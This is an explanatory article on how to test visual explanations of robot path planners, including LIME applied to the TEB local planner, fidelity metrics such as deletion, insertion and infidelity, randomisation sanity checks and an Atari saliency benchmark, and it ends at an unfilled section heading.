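# Evaluating Visual Explanations of Robot Planners: Cost, Fidelity, Stability and Usefulness to People

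## What is a visual explanation of a robot planner, and how is one computed?

A visual explanation of a robot planner is a picture that shows which parts of the robot's surroundings influenced the path it took. The planner is the part of a robot that turns a map or sensor readings, together with a goal, into a path, a trajectory or a motion command. Some planners are classical algorithms with hand-written rules, and others are trained networks, which roboticists often call policies. Both kinds produce their output without any explanation. To explain a decision, researchers run a second program that estimates how much each obstacle affected the path and colours the map accordingly. They call the result a post-hoc explanation because the program runs after the decision and doesn't change the planner.

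Halilović and Krivić produced such pictures for a wheeled indoor robot in *Towards Fast Visual Explanations of Local Path Planning with LIME and GAN* (2024). They hope engineers will use them for debugging, teachers will use them in lessons on path planning, and interested lay people will learn from them how the robot makes its choices. However, a coloured map looks just as convincing when it highlights an obstacle that the planner does not depend on, so the pictures need testing.

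### How the robot finds its way

Indoor robots commonly plan at two scales. *BSL* (2024) describes how this works in the navigation software of ROS (Robot Operating System), a widely used open-source collection of robot programs. A global planner first computes a route to the goal, called the global plan, on a map that the robot built earlier. The robot in *Social Robot Navigation with Adaptive Proxemics Based on Emotions* (2024) computes this plan with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The global plan does not account for a person who steps into the corridor a minute later, so a local planner steers the robot. Several times a second, it computes a short path, called the local plan, that follows the global plan while avoiding obstacles the sensors detect.

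Both planners read a costmap, a grid map of the surroundings in which each cell has a cost for driving there, high for obstacles and low for open floor. The software builds the grid in layers, as *Improving the ROS 2 Navigation Stack with Real-Time Local Costmap Updates* (2024) describes. One of them, the inflation layer, raises the cost of cells near an obstacle so that the robot keeps a margin. The robot in *NavPatch* (2026) uses cells five centimetres wide, publishes a corrected costmap five times a second and drives at up to 0.8 metres per second, so it can travel up to 16 centimetres between maps.

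That robot gets its local plans from TEB (timed elastic band), a planner first published in 2012. TEB treats the path as a band with a time attached to each point, and adjusts the band until the motion is quick, clear of obstacles and within the motors' limits. *Timed Elastic Band Online Trajektorienoptimierung*, the planner's page at its home university, TU Dortmund, recommends it for both robots that turn on the spot and car-like ones. Most of the direct work on explaining a local planner with coloured costmaps also uses TEB.

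People nearby don't see this planning process, only a robot that stops abruptly in front of a door, turns on the spot, or heads the wrong way. Halilović and Krivić worry that such abrupt moves surprise or even frighten bystanders and make them lose trust in the robot. People naturally ask why the robot moved as it did, and the question usually involves a comparison. In *Why did my robot choose this path?*, which deals with off-road robots, the user's question is why the planner recommends one path over another that the user expected.

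In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) asked 29 people with more than a year's experience of motion planning about failures and unexpected motions, and how they track down the reasons. One recurring procedure was to change the problem and solve it again, for example by moving the goal or relaxing a constraint, to see whether the planner then did what they wanted. For failures, a large proportion of the experts described relaxing or removing constraints. Some also asked for pictures, and one suggestion was to highlight in different colours why the robot had to move as it did. Nearly all of these people worked or studied at universities, and the test problems showed a simulated robot reaching with its arm, so the answers are much better evidence of what engineers find natural than of what a visitor in a corridor needs.

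### LIME on a local planner, step by step

LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, automates the engineers' habit of changing the problem and solving it again. Its inventors designed it in 2016 to explain single predictions of trained classifiers. It feeds many altered inputs into a system, records the outputs, and fits a simple formula to them, so it needs no access to the system's inner workings. Karalus, Halilovic and Lindner, in *Explanations In, Explanations Out*, pointed out that such a method suits both classical and learned navigation. They proposed a system and illustrated the result they hoped for with a drawing of a robot that makes a detour to avoid blocking the view of someone watching football. LIME would highlight the person's line of sight on the costmap, because without that region the robot would go straight on. Halilovic and Lindner turned the idea into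 working visual explanations in 2022 (Halilovic, 2025, *Explainable Robot Navigation*) and later added written ones.

In the version that Halilović and Krivić describe, the computation for one decision of the TEB planner runs as follows.

1. The program cuts the local costmap into segments with SLIC, an image-processing algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar value into compact patches. A segment may be a whole obstacle or one stretch of a longer wall, so the pieces need not match the objects a person would name.
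2. It makes altered copies of the map, called perturbations. In each copy some segments stay and free space replaces the rest, as though someone had carried those obstacles out of the room.
3. TEB plans again on every copy. The global plan, the robot's outline and its current velocities stay the same each time, so only the obstacles differ. (The method also needs a planner that gives the same path for the same input, which is why Halilović and Krivić avoided planners that sample at random.)
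4. For each new local plan the program measures the deviation from the global plan. It takes each point of the local plan, finds the distance to the closest point of the global plan, and adds these distances up.
5. It fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the deviation from the list of segments present.
6. It colours each segment by its coefficient in that regression.

In symbols, let the map have $d$ segments and let $z_i$ be 1 if segment $i$ stays and 0 if free space replaces it. A copy of the map is then a string of ones and zeros, $z$. Write $L(z)$ for the local plan that TEB returns on that copy and $G$ for the global plan. The deviation is

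$$D(z)=\sum_{p\in L(z)}\;\min_{q\in G}\lVert p-q\rVert_2 .$$

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, give the general LIME objective. With the deviation as the output to explain, and $n$ altered copies $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(n)}$, it asks for the coefficients $w_0,\dots,w_d$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi\big(z^{(k)}\big)\Big[D\big(z^{(k)}\big)-w_0-\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i\,z_i^{(k)}\Big]^2+\Omega(w).$$

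The expression in square brackets is the linear formula's error on one copy. The weight $\pi$ is larger for copies that resemble the real map, so accuracy matters most on those copies. The term $\Omega$ penalises complicated formulas, for instance by counting their nonzero coefficients, and an implementation may omit it.

A segment is green if its coefficient $w_i$ is positive, meaning that the local plan would deviate less from the global plan without that segment, and red if $w_i$ is negative, meaning that it would deviate more. The colour is stronger when $w_i$ is larger in magnitude. This can confuse people used to traffic lights, because an obstacle that pushes the robot off its route is green.

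Suppose the map contains only a bin and a piece of wall, and TEB plans on all four possible copies of it.

| Segments left on the map | Deviation (summed, in metres) |
|---|---|
| bin and wall | 3.0 |
| wall only | 0.4 |
| bin only | 3.6 |
| neither | 0.6 |

With equal weights and no penalty term, a segment's coefficient is the average change in deviation it causes. The bin adds 2.6 metres when the wall is there and 3.0 when it is not, so its coefficient is 2.8 and it turns bright green. The wall's coefficient is −0.4, so it turns faint red. For the real map, the fitted formula gives a deviation of 3.1 metres, while the true deviation is 3.0. The formula is slightly off because it adds the two effects separately, but the bin's effect depends on whether the wall is there.

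The error can be much larger. Suppose two chairs stand in a doorway, either one is enough to block it, and the deviation is 5 metres with one chair or both and zero with neither. The same regression gives each chair a coefficient of 2.5 and colours both green. But removing only one chair changes nothing, so the meaning attached to the colour ("without that segment, the plan would deviate less") is false for both chairs in this map. Giving more weight to copies close to the real map reduces the error but does not remove it. The colours show an average over many altered maps, but viewers will tend to read them as describing the real one.

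LIME also has to run TEB again for every altered map, so it cannot keep up with a planner that replans every 200 milliseconds. For live use, Halilović and Krivić trained an image-generating network to imitate LIME's pictures.

### Three doorways

Halilović and Krivić tried the method in their laboratory on TIAGo, a wheeled robot made by PAL Robotics. In each of three scenes, the global plan leads through a doorway.

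In the first scene, the doorway is free. TIAGo stands too close to the wall on its right and has to correct its position before going through, but otherwise the local plan mostly matches the global one, so there is very little deviation to explain. LIME colours the right wall green because it pushes the robot off the global path, and the left wall red because it keeps the robot near that path. Together, the two walls direct the robot into the doorway.

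In the second scene, a chair blocks the same doorway. TIAGo stops and rotates on the spot, trying to go left, and TEB fails to join the start and end of the local plan into one trajectory. The chair is green because the robot would follow the global plan without it. The wall is red because, without it, TEB could find a connected path round the chair, and that path would lie further from the global plan than the current partial path does. A viewer who takes red to mean "helps the robot along" will misread this scene, because the coefficient measures distance from the global plan, and the wall keeps the robot close to that plan by keeping it stuck.

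In the third scene, a table, a box and a wall form two doorways, and a rubbish bin suddenly blocks the right one, through which the global plan runs. TIAGo drives through the left one instead. The picture shows two obstacles in green, a round one strongly and a rectangular one less so. The robot would keep to the global plan if the round obstacle were removed, but would still make a smaller detour if only the rectangular one were. This picture comes closest to what a bystander would want to know, because the bin's sudden appearance, which prompts the question, also corresponds to the largest term in the regression.

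Halilović and Krivić, who know how TEB works, made the three readings themselves. The readings show that someone with that knowledge can make sense of the colours in simple rooms.

All three pictures are also limited to explaining why the local plan departs from the global plan. The global plan stands in for the path the user expected, although a person in the corridor has never seen it. The pictures cannot explain the global plan itself, because the procedure holds it fixed. This leaves out some ordinary behaviour, such as keeping far from a wall on an empty floor. According to the ROS documentation, TEB does not take the costmap's inflation radius into account. The wide berth comes from the global planner, which prefers cells with lower costmap values, and TEB follows the resulting route. Because the local plan does not deviate from the global plan here, a map of deviations cannot show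 why the robot stays so far from the wall.

### Other ways to score the obstacles

An attribution map is a picture that scores each segment or pixel by its influence on one decision. LIME is one of several ways to compute these scores.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, starts with an empty map. Put the obstacles back one at a time, in some order, and note how much the deviation changes when each one arrives. An obstacle's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

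$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ segments and $v(S)$ is the output when only the segments in $S$ are on the map. In the invented example the bin adds 3.0 metres if it comes first and 2.6 if it comes second, so its value is 2.8, the same as its LIME coefficient. With more than two segments the two methods generally disagree. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full map and the empty one (here 2.4 metres), a property that LIME coefficients need not have. The price is the number of combinations, $2^d$ in an exact computation, or 1,024 replanned maps for ten segments and more than a million for twenty. Researchers have applied the idea mostly to networks that forecast how vehicles or pedestrians will move, which are not planners. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) uses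 it to find which surrounding vehicles improve a forecast and which make it worse. There $v(S)$ is a measure of the forecast's accuracy, so a vehicle's score is its contribution to being right. An obstacle's score on a deviation map says nothing about whether the path was a good one. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (2021) shows what such scores can turn up: forecasting networks whose designers claimed to model interaction between people did not rely on interaction features when trained on popular datasets, though they did on a dataset of sports play.

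Region search looks for a small set of segments that accounts for the decision. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, built one for learned driving planners that take in six camera images and put out a trajectory. Their program cuts the images into patches and scores a set of patches $S$ on two counts. If the planner sees only $S$, with a neutral value everywhere else, the trajectory $\hat y(S)$ should stay close to the original $\hat y$. If it sees everything except $S$, the trajectory should move far away. With $V$ for all patches, the score is

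$$F(S)=-\lambda_{\text{suf}}\lVert \hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert_2+\lambda_{\text{nec}}\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2 ,$$

where the two $\lambda$ set the balance. Yang and colleagues want both halves because each can mislead alone: a set that suffices without being necessary may be redundant background, and a set whose removal upsets the planner without sufficing may only have disturbed the image in some general way. Finding the best set exactly is intractable, so the program adds whichever group of neighbouring patches raises $F$ most, repeats this, and then ranks the patches within each group in the same manner. A patch's score is the gain it brought when it joined. That makes it depend on what the search had already picked, and a patch that duplicates an earlier one can score close to nothing. The comparison behind the scores also differs from the one in the TIAGo pictures. Yang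 and colleagues measure distance from the trajectory the planner actually chose, so their map shows what supports that choice, where the deviation map shows what drives the robot from its route.

LIME, Shapley values and region search are all perturbation-based, meaning they change the input and run the planner again. Gradient-based maps instead take the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel or feature, which measures how fast the output would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount. These derivatives can vary sharply between neighbouring inputs, so SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages them over many slightly noisy copies of the input. Gradients require a differentiable system, usually a trained network whose internals are accessible, while perturbation requires only the ability to run the planner. Gradients may also miss the effects of large changes. In the third doorway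 scene, removing the bin moves the path from the left opening to the right one, but a derivative taken with the bin in place may not show this. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME give the same explanation on average when both use many samples. However, their variant adds small random noise to continuous features, and the proof does not cover deleting whole obstacles from a costmap.

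### Four qualities to measure

*Which LIME Should I Trust? (2025)*, a survey of LIME and its adaptations, lists fidelity and stability among the method's known problems. For a robot that shares its space with people, computing time and the person viewing the explanation also matter.

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches what the planner's output depends on; many papers call it faithfulness. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone repeats the computation or the scene changes slightly. Cost is the amount of computation an explanation needs, which determines whether it can appear while the robot is still moving. Usefulness to people is how much an explanation helps its viewers, especially those without robotics training, understand the planner and trust it as much as it deserves.

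Suppose the picture of the doorway with the chair matches TEB's behaviour exactly and shows the chair in green and the wall in red. A visitor who thinks red marks the object causing the problem will blame the wall and leave the chair where it is.

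## How can we test whether an explanation matches what the planner depends on?

The visitor in front of the blocked doorway misread a correct picture. A picture can also look right to people but be wrong about the planner, so researchers distinguish plausibility, which is how right an explanation looks to people, from fidelity, which is how well it matches what the planner depends on.

Halilović and Krivić judged the pictures from their image-generating network by eye. In the scene with the chair, the network coloured some less important parts of the right wall differently from LIME, which they accepted because the main obstacles still stood out. Comparing pictures by eye can show that they resemble each other, but not that either matches what the TEB planner depends on.

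Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) argued in *RISE* that human judgement is the wrong standard for fidelity. Researchers had often tested attribution maps for image classifiers by checking whether the highlighted area fell inside a box that people had drawn round the object. But a classifier may have learned to recognise cars by the road under them, in which case a map that highlights the road is correct but fails the test. The same can happen with a robot in a corridor. If TEB would have made a detour because of a table even without the new rubbish bin next to it, a faithful picture colours the table, even though people expect the bin to be the reason.

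In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave an example of plausibility without fidelity. They compared attribution maps for an image classifier with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in any photograph. The edge detector has no access to the classifier, yet its pictures looked very much like some of the maps and highlighted parts of the image that a person would think relevant to the answer.

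A fidelity test has to involve the planner. The tester changes the map, runs the planner again, and compares the result with what someone would expect from the explanation. Several methods of comparison exist, and they can disagree even on a very small map.

### Three obstacles and eight maps

Suppose a map has three obstacles. A and B stand one behind the other in a passage on the robot's route, and either one alone blocks the passage. C is a small box that makes the robot swerve slightly wider. The table shows made-up deviations from the global plan for all eight combinations of obstacles, and the predictions of the linear formula that LIME would fit to them if it weighted every combination equally.

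| Obstacles on the map | Deviation (m) | Linear formula (m) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| A, B | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| A, C | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| B, C | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| A, B, C | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The formula is $0.5+1.0\,z_A+1.0\,z_B+0.2\,z_C$, so A and B turn bright green and C pale green. The simplest test is to ask how well this formula fits. With $g(z)$ for the formula's prediction, $\pi$ for LIME's weights and $\bar D$ for the weighted mean of the deviations, the weighted $R^2$ is

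$$R^2_\pi=1-\frac{\sum_k \pi(z^{(k)})\,[D(z^{(k)})-g(z^{(k)})]^2}{\sum_k \pi(z^{(k)})\,[D(z^{(k)})-\bar D]^2}.$$

The numerator is, up to a constant factor, the weighted error in the LIME objective that Agarwal and colleagues wrote out. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the formula does no better than always predicting the mean. Here the formula is off by half a metre on every map. The squared errors add up to 2.0 and the squared differences from the mean add up to 6.08, so $R^2$ is about 0.67.

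That value correctly indicates that a sum of separate effects does not describe this planner well. However, an explanation with a high $R^2$ can still mislead. Suppose the fit gives weight only to the real map and the three maps with a single obstacle missing. Removing A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still blocks the passage, while removing C saves 0.2 metres. A formula with coefficients 0, 0 and 0.2 fits these four maps perfectly, so $R^2$ is 1, and the picture colours only C, the small box. The picture is accurate about single removals, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the two obstacles blocking the passage do not affect the detour.

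$R^2$ can also be misleadingly high when LIME fits its formula to too few altered maps. A linear formula for $d$ segments has $d+1$ coefficients, so it can pass exactly through $d+1$ suitably different maps, whatever the planner does. It is therefore better to compute $R^2$ on maps that LIME did not use for the fit. In a scene like TIAGo's free doorway, where the robot barely leaves its route, the denominator of $R^2$ is close to zero, so small errors can make $R^2$ very low even for a harmless picture. Since $R^2$ needs a fitted formula, it can't be used to compare LIME with a gradient map or a region search.

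### Removing and restoring obstacles in order

The deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues need only a ranking of the inputs, so they work for any attribution map. In the deletion test for an image classifier, the tester removes pixels a few at a time, highest-scoring first, and records the probability that the classifier assigns to its original answer. If the map is right, the probability falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly and the area should be large.

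For a local planner, the deviation can take the place of the probability. Let $N$ be the set of all segments, $S_k$ the $k$ segments with the highest scores, and $D(S)$ the deviation when only the segments in $S$ are on the map. With the trapezoid rule, the two areas are

$$\text{Del}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{D(N\setminus S_{k-1})+D(N\setminus S_k)}{2\,D(N)},\qquad \text{Ins}=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{D(S_{k-1})+D(S_k)}{2\,D(N)} .$$

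Dividing by $D(N)$ makes the real map's deviation equal to 1. (The curve can rise above 1 if some obstacles keep the robot near its route, as the red wall does in TIAGo's doorway.)

LIME's coefficients give the ranking A, B, C. The deviation starts at 2.2 metres, and removing A, then B, then C takes it to 2.2, 0.2 and 0, for a deletion area of about 0.53. Scoring A, B and C by removing each one alone gives 0, 0 and 0.2, and so the ranking C, A, B. Removing them in that order gives deviations of 2.2, 2.0, 2.0 and 0, and an area of about 0.77. LIME's ranking correctly scores better on the test because its area is smaller.

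Redundancy causes the difference. As with the two chairs in the doorway, removing one obstacle at a time never produces a map with the passage open. C ranks first only because no other obstacle duplicates its small effect. Even a single piece of furniture can cause this problem, because SLIC may split a large cupboard into two patches, either of which blocks the way.

A third ranking shows that deletion and insertion can contradict each other.

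| Ranking | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| A, C, B | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C, A, B | 0.77 | 0.53 |

The ranking A, C, B has the best insertion area and the worst deletion area. Adding A to an empty map is nearly enough to recreate the detour, and adding B after A contributes nothing. But the detour disappears only when both A and B are removed. The two tests therefore measure different things about the planner, and anyone who publishes only one area has chosen between them without saying so.

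A similar split appears with image classifiers. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), concentrated maps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. The paper favours deletion because the first altered images are still close to the real one, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image such as a black rectangle. This argument is weaker for a costmap, because insertion then starts from an empty floor, which robots do encounter.

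Both areas depend only on how the scores are ranked. Coefficients of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2 give the same areas as 1.00, 0.99 and 0.98, although the second set would make the small box almost as bright as the obstacles that block the passage. Differences between methods may also come partly from how much computation each one used. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Petsiuk and colleagues reported a deletion area of 0.108 for their own method and 0.122 for LIME with one widely used classifier, and insertion areas of 0.727 and 0.694. But their method used 8,000 altered copies of each image for that classifier, and LIME used 1,000.

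### Keeping a region, and taking it away

A planner outputs a whole path, but the deviation reduces it to one number, so a plan that passes the bin on the left can have the same deviation as one that passes it on the right. Yang and colleagues' region search combined two measures that avoid this problem by comparing trajectories point by point. Sufficiency, $-\lVert \hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert_2$, reaches its maximum of zero when the regions in $S$ alone reproduce the original trajectory $\hat y$. Necessity, $\lVert \hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2$, is high when removing those regions changes the trajectory substantially.

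In the example with three obstacles, the change in deviation can serve as the distance between trajectories. Obstacles A and B are interchangeable. Either one alone has a sufficiency of −0.2 and a necessity of 0, because it nearly reproduces the detour but removing it changes nothing. C has a sufficiency of −2.0 and a necessity of 0.2. Together, A and B score well on both measures, at −0.2 and 2.0. A ranking can be built by repeatedly adding the obstacle that improves the score most. Necessity alone puts C first, as single removals do. Sufficiency alone gives A, C, B, because B adds nothing once A is included. The equally weighted sum gives A, B, C. This is a good reason to use both measures, although the result depends on the weights.

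Two explanations can be compared fairly only at equal size, because a set that contains the whole map is perfectly sufficient, and removing everything usually changes the path a great deal. A distance in metres also doesn't reflect how much a change matters, since a shift of 30 centimetres counts the same on an open floor as beside someone's foot.

### Do the scores add up?

A viewer who sees two bright green obstacles will probably assume that removing both helps more than removing one. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, turned that assumption into a test. Their measure, infidelity, compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs. For a system $f$, an input $x$, scores $\Phi$ and a random alteration $I$ that the tester subtracts from the input, it is

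$$\text{INFD}(\Phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{T}\Phi(f,x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big].$$

On a costmap, the alteration is the removal of a random set of segments $R$. With $\phi_i$ for the score of segment $i$, the formula becomes

$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in R}\phi_i-\big[D(N)-D(N\setminus R)\big]\Big)^2\Big].$$

Lower infidelity is better. An older test measured the correlation between the two quantities instead of their squared difference. Correlation ignores scale, so scores ten times too large would pass that test, but they would raise infidelity.

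The weakness of infidelity is that the tester has to choose how often each removal occurs, and this choice can reverse which explanation rates better for the same planner and map. If the tester removes one obstacle at a time, with equal probability, the scores 0, 0 and 0.2 have an infidelity of zero, and LIME's scores of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2 have an infidelity of 0.67. If all eight possible removals (including removing nothing) are equally likely, LIME's infidelity falls to 0.5 and that of the other scores rises to 1.0.

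Yeh and colleagues proved that this holds much more generally. If each alteration is a tiny change to one feature, the gradient has the lowest infidelity. If each alteration removes one whole feature, the best scores come from removing each feature on its own. If the alterations remove sets of features drawn from one particular distribution, the best scores are Shapley values. An infidelity value therefore means little unless the tester also publishes the alterations used, and choosing them means deciding which questions people should be able to answer from the picture.

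Low infidelity does not guarantee correct colours either. For the eight equally likely removals, the lowest possible infidelity is about 0.31, with scores of 0.75 for A, 0.75 for B and −0.05 for C. C would therefore be coloured red, even though it adds 0.2 metres to the deviation in every map where it appears. No pair of scores for A and B fits both the cases where one is removed and the cases where both are, and the optimal solution offsets part of that error through C's score.

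### Planning every combination

These calculations were easy because the table held every possible map. Nobody can fill in such a table for most systems that researchers try to explain. A photograph has too many pixels for anyone to list every possible image, and *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) points out that in general nobody knows what the correct saliency map for an image classifier would be.

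A classical local planner with a simple costmap is an exception. Each map needs only one run, because TEB does not sample at random. If each of the 1,024 maps for ten segments takes 200 milliseconds, the whole table takes about three and a half minutes. That is much too slow for a moving robot but fast enough for an overnight test on a few dozen recorded scenes. Twenty segments would take more than two days per scene, so there is a practical limit on the number of segments.

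The full table gives the exact Shapley values and the exact LIME coefficients for any choice of weights, so a tester can measure the error of an estimate made from a few samples. In the example, the exact Shapley values are 1.0, 1.0 and 0.2, the same as the equally weighted LIME coefficients. The table also contains every deletion and insertion curve, so a tester can compare an area of 0.53 with the range possible on this map. It is the lowest area any ranking can reach, and the highest is 0.80.

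It can also expose a failure that $R^2$ does not detect. Suppose LIME samples only the six maps on which at least one of A and B remains. On these maps, the deviation is 2.0 metres without C and 2.2 metres with it, so LIME fits them perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1 and coefficients of zero for A and B. Even a check on new maps of the same kind would find no error. Testing the two missing maps, where A and B are both removed and the passage is open, would reveal the mistake.

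This would be unlikely with two redundant obstacles, since a quarter of random copies lack both if each segment is dropped half the time. But if SLIC cuts a barrier into six patches and any one of them is enough to block the way, only one copy in 64 opens the passage. A run with 50 copies then has about a 45 per cent chance of containing no such copy, in which case the barrier would get no colour.

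The values are exact only for the chosen segments, replacement method and path measure. They don't show whether free space was a sensible replacement, or what the robot would do a few seconds later if it drove through the altered room.

### Randomisation checks

Where no one can fill in the table, researchers have tried to catch bad explanations by damaging the system being explained. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. After each step they recomputed the attribution maps and compared them with the originals. Randomizing the weights removes what the network learned about birds, for example, so a map that still highlights the same parts of a bird cannot be showing what the network learned.

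Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which combines gradients with the activity of a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation, a popular variant that produces crisp pictures, failed because its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was randomized. Two other methods gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of the network had been randomized, so someone comparing them by eye would have missed that the positive and negative scores had been shuffled. This shuffling made the correlation between the signed maps drop to zero almost immediately.

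In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Guided Backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had not learned to connect digits with their names.

These checks can reject a method but can't confirm one. A program that turned the network's weights into random colours would pass them, because new weights would produce new colours. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) uses the layer-by-layer check on a new image classifier and takes the low similarity between the maps as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the classifier sees. The check alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Even a failure may have more than one cause. *Revisiting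 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the outcome depends on the images used. Guided Backpropagation also passed when tested on purpose-built pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label.

A tester can change TEB's settings or swap in another planner, since TEB has no learned weights to scramble. LIME runs the planner on every altered map, so its colours will reflect any change in the resulting paths. Halilović and Krivić's image-generating network is more likely to fail this test because it never runs the planner. It receives a picture of the costmap with the robot's position and the two plans drawn on it. If another planner drew the same path as TEB in front of the chair but would behave differently without the chair, the network would get the same input for both planners and would have no basis for colouring them differently.

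### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied both kinds of test to systems that act. They trained networks to play Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, and compared five methods of computing attribution maps on 1,000 states from each game. All five methods alter the screen and measure the network's output. Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square at a time, Noise Sensitivity blurs one circle at a time, RISE hides random parts of the screen, and LIME switches segments on and off. SARFA scores a region by how specifically it affects the chosen action rather than the alternatives.

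In the randomisation check, most of the maps changed as they should. But the Noise Sensitivity maps hardly changed when the output layer was randomised, although this layer has the most direct effect on the decision. Huber and colleagues traced the problem to the method's scoring formula, which adds up changes in all possible actions. When they used only the chosen action, the maps depended far more strongly on the output layer.

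LIME looked suspicious on one of three similarity measures, the one that compares edges in the two pictures. This is probably because all LIME maps of the same screen share the same segments, so the borders stay the same while the colours change. The same would happen on a costmap. To compare two LIME pictures of one room, a tester should compare the coefficients segment by segment, not the images.

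For the insertion test, Huber and colleagues started from a completely altered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time. They left out deletion because it is too similar to the way these methods make their maps. The four versions of the test used altered pixels that were either black, which resembles an empty background in most Atari games, or random. They measured either the network's estimate of future reward or the advantage, which is the part of that estimate due to the chosen action rather than the overall situation. The table shows the mean areas for Pac-Man, and larger areas are better.

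| Method | Reward, black | Advantage, black | Reward, random | Advantage, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 1.23 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.75 | −0.03 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.70 | 0.76 | −0.74 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 1.10 | −0.01 |
| LIME (SLIC segments) | 2.47 | 0.67 | 0.62 | −0.36 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.85 | −0.22 |

Occlusion Sensitivity finds what drives the reward estimate far better than a random map when the test uses black pixels, but worse than a random map when the test uses random pixels. The method itself covers squares in black. When Huber and colleagues switched it to grey, it did very well in the random-pixel test but only about as well as a random map in the black-pixel test. SARFA was the best at explaining the choice of action, but in the maps they inspected it never marked the game's score display as relevant,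 though the score is a good indicator of how well the game is going.

When the test measured the advantage and used random pixels, the random maps did better than all five methods in Frostbite and Space Invaders. The margins were tiny. In Frostbite it was 0.40 for the random maps against 0.38, with a standard deviation of 1.2 over the 1,000 states. It is therefore safer to conclude that the methods did no better than chance, rather than worse than chance. No method did well on all four versions of the test in every game, even though Huber and colleagues searched 4,918 combinations of settings for ones that would.

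LIME with SLIC segments came first or second on all four versions in Breakout, the game with the most variable results. In the other games, it also did well on the version that uses black pixels, the closest to replacing an obstacle with free space. This is mildly encouraging for the TIAGo pictures, but LIME makes its maps with the same kind of replacement, so good results on that version are easier to achieve than they look. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) repeats the benchmark's main recommendation, to work out first which kind of alteration suits the task.

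### Forecasters that ignore the neighbours

An attribution method can also test a claim about a system. *You Mostly Walk Alone* used Shapley values to test the claim that forecasting networks account for interactions, such as one pedestrian slowing down to let another pass.

The study scored the moving person's own past path and each neighbour by how much they improved the forecast. These networks represent each neighbour as a node in a graph, and cutting the node's link has the same effect as removing that person from the scene, without leaving a grey patch. The study kept the most helpful neighbour's score from each scene and averaged these scores across scenes. As a control, it added a random person from another time or place, who should not affect the forecast.

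On three standard datasets of pedestrians and traffic, the best neighbour scored close to zero, almost the same as the random stranger. On recordings of professional basketball games, real neighbours mattered and clearly outscored the stranger. A much simpler test, removing all the neighbours at once, gave similar results. The average error of one well-known network, Trajectron++, rose from 0.30 to 0.31 on the most common pedestrian dataset, did not change on a large driving dataset, and rose from 4.86 to 6.62 on the basketball data.

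Two different tests agree, which makes this one of the more convincing uses of attribution. But the scores only measure whether neighbours make the forecast more accurate. A neighbour who shifts the forecast without improving it would score zero, so the scores support the claim that the network gains nothing from the neighbours better than the claim that it ignores them. The scores also don't show that pedestrians ignore each other, since a network may have failed to learn an influence that exists.

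The random stranger would be easy to copy on a costmap. A tester could put a chair in a corner of the map where it doesn't change the local plan, whatever other objects are present, and then compute the explanation. The chair's correct score is zero, so any colour on it is an error that the tester can measure without running the planner on every combination of objects.

### A newer test on driving planners

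In 2026, Yang and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on three learned planners, using 1,000 samples from recorded city driving. These planners are closer to robots than Atari games are, because they output a trajectory. Yang and colleagues' region search did better than RISE on both tests with every planner.

This result should be given less weight because the search optimises for nearly the same thing that the tests measure. The search ranks regions by sufficiency, which the insertion test measures, and necessity, which the deletion test measures, using the same regions and the same replacement as the tests. RISE does not optimise for either measure. A more independent comparison would be to remove random pairs of regions and check whether their scores predict the change in the trajectory, since the search does not optimise for that.

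## How do the replacement, the measured output and the time span change a fidelity score?

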